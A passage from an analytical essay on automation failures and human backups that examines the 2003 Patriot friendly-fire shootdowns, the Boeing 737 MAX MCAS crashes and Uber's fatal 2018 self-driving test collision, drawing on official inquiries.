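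Sources disagree about how much time the Patriot crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while the British board gives about a minute. The board's figure is probably the better guide, because Hawley mentions the shorter one only in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. If the crew had a minute, they could realistically have waited for the flight path to change, though their training discouraged it.

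### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery, believing its radar had targeted the plane. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a 2004 news story, reports that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board adds only that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

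Neither account establishes how the Patriot's computer classified the F-16, what the battery's crew did, or whether anyone had told the pilot where friendly batteries were. The event clearly shows that identification failed, but it cannot support a finding about Patriot's software or operators.

Pilots already knew that Patriots were a danger to them. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was among his top concerns. It is unknown whether the same worry influenced the F-16 pilot.

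### The F/A-18, 2 April

White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18 when a Patriot shot him down near Karbala, in central Iraq. Central Command took more than twenty months to publish a summary of its investigation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts that summary. One battery misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The Post says the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

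The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both used the same kind of radar and software. Two reports are much better than one only if their errors are independent. The Vincennes's crew had also believed that two sources confirmed that the aircraft was an F-14.

The summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. According to Hawley's 2017 account, there was no Iraqi missile, and electromagnetic interference had produced a false radar track. The Patriot interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker as it approached, and found White's jet. In his 2007 report, however, Hawley had described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version. The remedy depends on which account is right. If the computer misclassified a real aircraft, better classification criteria or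 a working IFF check might have saved it. A false track has no transponder to answer an IFF query, so the remedy would have to be detecting interference or checking the track against another sensor.

Hawley's account of the order to fire also differs from the Post's. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, Hawley writes, the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten.

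Central Command's wording fits Hawley's account better than the Post's paraphrase does. As NBC News Clone quotes the summary, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles then launched. The quoted passage mentions no separate order to fire. It says that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the summary gave no more detail. If Hawley is right, the precaution adopted after the first shootdown contributed to the second, because it gave a preparatory order the effect of a command to fire.

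An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. White's father, relaying what Navy officials had told him, said the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after White saw them launch, which left very little time to recognise the mistake and act on it. A Central Command spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the board's recommendation was apparently not followed.

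The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission, and Hawley thinks the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so the restriction was never tested.

### Faults that were already known

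Between August 2003 and June 2004, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance. It cautioned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three shortfalls.

One deficiency was the "very poor" performance of Mode 4 IFF, which was no surprise because the system had done badly in many training exercises. The committee wrote that it "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a lasting fix. It wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and create safe return corridors to give pilots some protection if IFF failed again.

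Another was poor sharing of information. Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft lacked the links and software to routinely exchange data and agree on what they were tracking, though planners tended to assume that they did so. A battery could be "very much alone", as in the Tornado case. But communication alone was not enough. In the F/A-18 case, the two batteries were in contact with their command centre and reinforced each other's mistake.

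The remaining shortfall was that Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, in which automatic operation makes sense. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews faced only a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The committee recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

Identification faults persisted long after 2003. The IFF and data link on the cruiser Gettysburg had been failing for weeks before the ship fired on two US fighters in December 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the strike group had done essentially nothing about the IFF faults. On the night of the shootdown, the data link was down for about three hours. The ship's watch believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's systems showed the two fighters as "unknown". A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software problem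 affected other ships as well. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The short official account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions none of these equipment failures. It attributes the shootdown to insufficient joint training, weak backup for the captain and poor cohesion. According to TWZ, the full investigation blamed the captain more directly, partly because he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable opportunity to discover that an approaching aircraft's transponder was broken.

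### Undisciplined automation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how Patriot crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of them. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

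The team's answer began with what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate a task and users adopt the result without thinking enough about how it changes the work left to people. Patriot's operators were responsible for whatever the computer could not handle, including noticing when it had misclassified something. Army tests had already shown that it sometimes made such errors, but developers did not fully correct them, and the warnings did not make it into the crews' training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

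Training made this less likely. Crews practised firing procedures much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a routine until they had mastered it. The Army's inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Hawley, it had reduced crew experience and individual training after the 1991 war, when confidence in Patriot was high.

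Hawley concludes that the crews showed automation bias, but traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The term only partly describes the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had very little evidence to weigh against the computer's classification. Their training to trust the system mattered mainly because it discouraged them from waiting.

Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he had some stake in being right. His diagnosis gained support in 2006, when the Army tested software it had revised after the war. His team had warned that the test crews were poorly prepared, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still common. This is consistent with a training problem, but without a well-trained crew for comparison, the test could not show how much of the trouble came from training rather than the software.

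By 2017 the Army had increased oversight of firing decisions and was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but it had not substantially lengthened their training. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

### Two error rates

US Patriot batteries carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Those two are 18% of the total, an error rate the Army considered unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same thirty days, so Patriots engaged friendly aircraft on about 0.005% of sorties.

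| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |
| Share of friendly sorties that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Share of threatening ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged | 9 ÷ 9 | 100% |

The 18% figure is the probability that a Patriot engagement had the wrong target. A commander needs this figure when deciding how far to trust a recommendation to fire. It does not measure the software's accuracy, because it omits any misclassified tracks that did not lead to a launch. It is also imprecise, because with only two errors in eleven engagements, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

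The second figure, the average risk per friendly flight, understates the danger to aircraft that passed near a Patriot battery, because many of the 41,000 sorties probably never came near one. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was even lower.

The first two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by roughly 4,600 to 1 (the committee rounds this to 4,000 to 1). Suppose Iraq had fired 198 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft. The share of mistaken engagements would have fallen from 18% to 1%, although friendly pilots would have been no safer. With only nine missiles, reaching 1% would have required a risk of about one shootdown in 450,000 sorties, or 1/22 of the actual risk.

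The committee's verdict of "substantial success" covered only missile defence. It judged eight of the nine engagements to be successes and the ninth a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. The verdict is fair for missile defence, but the measure behind it leaves out mistaken shots, so a battery that fired at every object in the sky could score equally well.

### Whether operator error explains the shootdowns

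Operator error is an obvious explanation for the Tornado shootdown, because a crew fired at a friendly aircraft. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), tests that explanation with a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The method treats an accident as a failure of control. Each level of an organisation is supposed to keep the level below it within safe limits, and the analyst asks which limits were missing or ineffective, and why.

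The crew had few good alternatives. Mode 1 codes would have provided a second way to recognise the Tornado, but batteries normally received them over a data link. This battery had no such link, so the crew would have had to get the codes elsewhere and type them in. Calling battalion headquarters through the neighbouring battery would probably have taken too long, and overriding the computer would have gone against their training.

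McCarthy finds that higher levels of command had more opportunity to act. The battalion allowed the battery to operate with only one working means of identification. It could have sent narrower missile criteria by voice for the crew to enter by hand. The Tornado's air wing checked only one IFF mode before take-off. The land and air commands had liaison staff at each other's headquarters, yet they sent aircraft past a battery without coordinating the route. The headquarters above them had no adequate policy for checking IFF during a mission.

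The thesis relies on the British and Defense Science Board summaries, so it is not independent evidence about what happened. Its method looks for weaknesses at every level, so it is likely to find some, and it does not rank them. Still, the thesis makes a good case that operator error alone does not explain the deaths. The crew's decision to fire was one cause, and the British board thought that waiting would probably have prevented them. But the crew followed its rules and training, and another crew with the same preparation might well have done the same.

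Operator error played a larger part in the F/A-18 shootdown, which McCarthy does not analyse. Central Command found that soldiers had broken launch procedures, and in Hawley's account the tactical director did not foresee the effect of his order to make the launchers "ready". But that order was dangerous only because the batteries were in automatic mode and the launchers' standby setting was the only remaining safeguard. A reprimand would not have changed how the system responded to "ready" in automatic mode, but requiring a separate command to fire would have given the director a chance to catch the mistake.

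## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, false readings from one sensor caused an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

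On the 737 MAX, the computer acted on a mistake by itself, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 had to decide whether to act on a computer's mistaken classification. Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and undo the result.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

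The MAX risked failing the handling rules without a correction, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review's specialists came from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing's correction was software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, a tail surface. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", this surface so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls.

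The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version of MCAS, which worked as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.
2. The flight computer compared the angle-of-attack reading with a threshold that varied with the aircraft's speed.
3. If the reading was above the threshold, the computer moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
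4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, the computer moved the stabiliser back.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not check it against the other. With a working sensor, pushing the nose down lowered the reading and MCAS stopped, but a faulty sensor could keep reporting a high angle whatever the aircraft did. MCAS then never moved the stabiliser back, and each time the pilots corrected the trim, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

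Boeing had concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim after each. But partial corrections let the error accumulate. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reversed only 2, five activations would leave the aircraft 2.5 degrees out of trim.

Pilots could stop MCAS altogether with two "cutout" switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

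### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one. A Florida repair firm, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The mechanic should have tested the sensor after fitting it. He gave investigators photographs as proof of the work, but they showed a different aircraft.

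That detail comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to landing. MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and the crew trimmed it back up. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told them how to respond. The captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

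After landing, the captain reported warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and another warning light. He did not report the stick shaker or that the crew had used the cutout switches. The next crew therefore did not know that the aircraft had been trimming itself nose-down, or how the previous crew had stopped it.

Flight 610 left Jakarta the following morning with the same faulty sensor. The stick shaker started at take-off, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots did not use the cutout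 switches. They countered each activation with trim, but only partly reversed the last few before the aircraft dived into the sea.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The left sensor on Ethiopian 302 failed just after take-off. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. As on Lion Air 610, the stick shaker started, the captain's instruments showed the wrong airspeed and altitude, and MCAS activated once the crew retracted the flaps.

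The Ethiopian Airlines crew had information that the Lion Air pilots did not. After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

The captain only partly reversed the first nose-down movement, so the aircraft was still out of trim after he fully reversed the second. The crew then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim motor, which stopped MCAS but left the pilots pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

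Three days after the crash the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### What the Indonesian inquiry found

In its October 2019 final report on Lion Air 610, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors, which World of Aviation reproduced from extracts in The Aviation Herald.

| Area | Contributing factors |
|---|---|
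| Design and certification | Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong. Those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the alarms a failure would set off, made reliance on one sensor seem acceptable. That reliance left MCAS vulnerable to a false reading. |
| Information for pilots | Manuals and training did not cover MCAS. An alert meant to show that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work. |
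| Maintenance and records | The repair firm miscalibrated the sensor and did not notice. Investigators could not establish that anyone had tested it properly after installation. The previous crew did not record the stick shaker or their use of the cutout procedure. |
| Crew performance | The pilots could not manage the alarms, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls together. Weaknesses already noted in their training reappeared. |

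News outlets summarised the inquiry's list of factors differently. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, called Boeing the catalyst for the disaster but said the other factors were also necessary. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) described an unbroken chain of faulty design, poor pilot performance and maintenance oversights, while DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) emphasised design and pilot training. All three are fair readings, because the inquiry did not rank the factors.

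The Ethiopian crash helps rank the contributing factors. It involved a different airline and crew, and an aircraft with no known technical trouble, yet it followed much the same course. Lion Air's poor records and Xtra's miscalibration may have been necessary for the first crash, but a MAX could crash without either. The reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about pilots were present both times. The comparison makes these design factors more urgent to fix, although two accidents are not a controlled experiment and both crews also made mistakes.

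### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classified this failure in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and counter it quickly. The classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

The NTSB examined how Boeing had tested that expectation. In a flight simulator, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not face the stick shaker or the warnings about airspeed and altitude that a real sensor failure would produce.

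On the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight, the crews faced multiple alarms at once. Several checklists could have applied, and the cockpit did not show which was most urgent. The three crews responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alarms could affect pilots' responses.

The NTSB's finding was about the design process. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the board had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

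The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. They included requiring Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alarm that could accompany a failure, extending the same requirement to other airliners, and developing better ways to test assumptions about pilots. The board also wanted cockpit systems to show crews more clearly which action to take first.

The technical review examined how quickly manufacturers expected pilots to act. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react, and manufacturers seemed to have adopted this four-second total as a design assumption. The review found no studies supporting the figure. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

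A few seconds made a large difference to how far the stabiliser moved:

| Situation | Calculation | Stabiliser movement |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification test of an out-of-trim aircraft | 0.2 degrees per second × 3 seconds | 0.6 degrees |
| False MCAS activation with the assumed pilot response | 0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds | 1.1 degrees |
| First MCAS activation on Ethiopian 302 | 0.27 degrees per second × 9 seconds | 2.4 degrees |

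The first MCAS activation on Ethiopian 302 moved the stabiliser about twice as far as the maximum Boeing had assumed and four times as far as in the certification test.

In a Boeing simulator in November 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee's staff found the result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share those documents. The test showed that even a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time to respond. One response was not enough to estimate how often pilots would fail, but it was a good reason for Boeing to test more people.

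### How MCAS grew during certification

Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare situation, high-speed turns at high angles of attack. During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds.

The technical review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after this change. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it did not revise the earlier assessment. Its analysis of sensor failures had considered only the worst combination, one angle-of-attack sensor lost and the other giving false readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic and did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed the simpler failure that occurred in both crashes, a single sensor reading too high.

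The reviewers also questioned one of Boeing's probability calculations. Boeing classified a false activation in some less common flight conditions as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. A system failure with a probability as high as one in 10,000 would then meet the target. The reviewers thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

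Some Boeing employees had questioned the safety of MCAS before the crashes. One asked in 2015 whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The chief project engineer who approved the redesign later told House staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

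Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Investigators found a financial motive for keeping training to a minimum. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees had planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

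The FAA was poorly placed to catch any of this. It had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, eventually including approval of the safety documents covering MCAS. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the ten-second test, and House staff found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

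The two investigations interpreted this record differently. The House staff described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and excessive delegation by the FAA. The technical review said that delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved. It found that the FAA had received some information about MCAS, but that the information was scattered across so many documents and groups that its importance was hard to see. The review's members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. One party's staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsher, but internal emails and interviews support its specific claims.

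In November 2025 a US judge dismissed the criminal fraud case against Boeing at the Justice Department's request, after the company agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report on flight 302 in December 2022. The bureau gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by false sensor data, and called the activation unrecoverable. The NTSB published its objections within days. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures available at the time. It also criticised the Ethiopian investigators for saying too little about the crew's performance and how the airline had prepared its pilots after the Lion Air crash.

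Flight recorder data support much of the NTSB's argument. The crew did not fully restore the trim before using the cutout switches, and they apparently turned the motor back on, contrary to the FAA's directive. They also left the engines near take-off power, so the aircraft kept accelerating. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had controlled a MAX with the same kind of failure, although it took a third pilot to recognise the problem.

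There is also good evidence that the Ethiopian crew faced a harder task than the procedure implied. The technical review found that the manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the aircraft gets further out of trim. Pilots who used the cutout switches before restoring the trim could therefore stop MCAS but still struggle to correct the stabiliser. The MAX training syllabus did not specifically teach this. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, but the first officer had only 207.

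Calling the whole flight "unrecoverable" is therefore too strong, though the word may fit the last few seconds. The NTSB's evidence shows that recovery was possible, but not that most crews would have managed it. In its 2019 report, the NTSB had endorsed the principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error. The explanation should include the crew's mistakes because other airlines can learn from them, but those mistakes do not make the design any safer.

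The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault that originated in manufacturing, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The cause matters for maintenance and for Boeing's liability, but MCAS should have been able to tolerate either failure. Both inquiries had a potential conflict of interest, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and the NTSB represented the United States, where Boeing built the aircraft.

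### Testing a human backup

A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on pilots as the backup, but Boeing's tests left out most of what made the real failure confusing. If a safety case relies on a human as the backup for a failure, it must include tests of how that human performs during that failure.

For MCAS, this would have meant feeding a false angle-of-attack reading into a realistic simulator, reproducing every resulting alarm, and letting MCAS activate repeatedly. The pilots should have been ordinary airline crews who did not know what was coming. The technical review noted that test pilots know which malfunction to expect and that Boeing's test pilots were not representative of airline pilots. The trim wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce the forces pilots would feel in the aircraft,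 so tests there could mislead.

Such a test would have measured how many crews recovered and how long they took. Bad results would have been enough to reject the "major" classification and change the design, though good results would not have proved that pilots could cope, because no simulator fully reproduces the surprise of a real emergency. Boeing eventually redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per high-angle event, which leaves far less for the pilots to correct. The same need for testing applies to other human backups, including the safety driver in Uber's 2018 test-car collision.

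Organizations that give people a new procedure still need to test whether they will follow it. After a Helios Airways 737 lost cabin pressure and crashed in 2005, the FAA required 737 pilots to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard a major US airline's 737 when the horn went off, and the crew did not put on their masks.

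## Uber's fatal test-car collision in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, which was testing its software on public roads. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber relied on a person to step in when the automation failed. That person, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash.

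According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car could have stopped in well under half that distance. The board therefore had to explain why neither the software nor the operator braked in time.

### The last six seconds

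The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined the readings, classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. The car was in the right one of two through lanes, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Category | Predicted path | Other events |
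|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | None yet | None | Vasquez looks down. |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg. |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her as a new object. |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | The car is 243 feet from the point of impact. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
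| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible. The software holds back hard braking. |
| About 1 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
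| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel. |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why the software mispredicted her path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical documents behind the main report, explains how the software predicted where objects would go. The software gave each object a goal based on its category, such as driving along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It then combined that goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to generate possible paths.

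When an object's category changed, the software treated it as a new object and stopped using its earlier positions. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for this design. Herzberg was walking across the road, so a series of positions would have shown her heading for the car's lane. But her category kept changing, and each time the software started again from a single position. The software gave objects in the "other" category no goal, assumed they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were already in the car's way.

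The lost history is only part of the explanation. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so it had some history to work with. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to bicycles.

The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a marked crosswalk. It could still have predicted that movement from the person's speed and direction, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB explains this failure inconsistently: one passage says it happened because she was not at a crosswalk, while the board's analysis treats the misclassification and the missing goal as separate limitations.

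Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests. Their training used motorised dummies to teach them to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber left this known hazard to the operators instead of designing the software to account for it.

Each time Uber's software put Herzberg in a new category, it lost the evidence of where she was going. The Patriot's computer in the Tornado case, by contrast, would probably have corrected itself given more time.

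Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on software it had revised with the crash in mind, so the result is better evidence that these faults could be fixed than that the new version was safe in general.

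### The one-second delay before hard braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (one g is the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a step called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the software gave no alert at the start of it.

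Uber added the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these collisions. Waiting one second filters out any false alarm that disappears within that time, but it also delays the car's response to every real emergency by a second.

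The car was already slowing for a planned right turn, so its speed fell slightly during the delay.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled during the delay | Average of 43.2 and 40.5 mph = 61.4 feet per second, for 1 second | 61 feet (19 metres) |
| Distance left when the delay ended | About 58 feet per second × 0.2 seconds | 12 feet |
| Braking needed to stop within the full 73 feet | 63.4² ÷ (2 × 73) = 27.5 feet per second squared | About 0.85 g |

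Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it could in principle have stopped a few feet short of Herzberg if it had braked immediately when the software recognised the emergency, but the software did not allow braking that hard. The margin is so small that rounding in the recorded times could eliminate it.

After the one-second delay, the car would brake up to its permitted limit if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development. The rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable is much more difficult to defend, because the delay had already allowed time to rule out a false alarm, and a slower impact is less likely to kill.

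Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and at the permitted rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g. The car had 1.2 seconds before impact, so by a rough calculation it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

Uber has since removed the delay, quadrupled how quickly braking may build up, and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the impact of a crash it can't avoid. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, so its result doesn't show whether the changes would cause problems at higher speeds.

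### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

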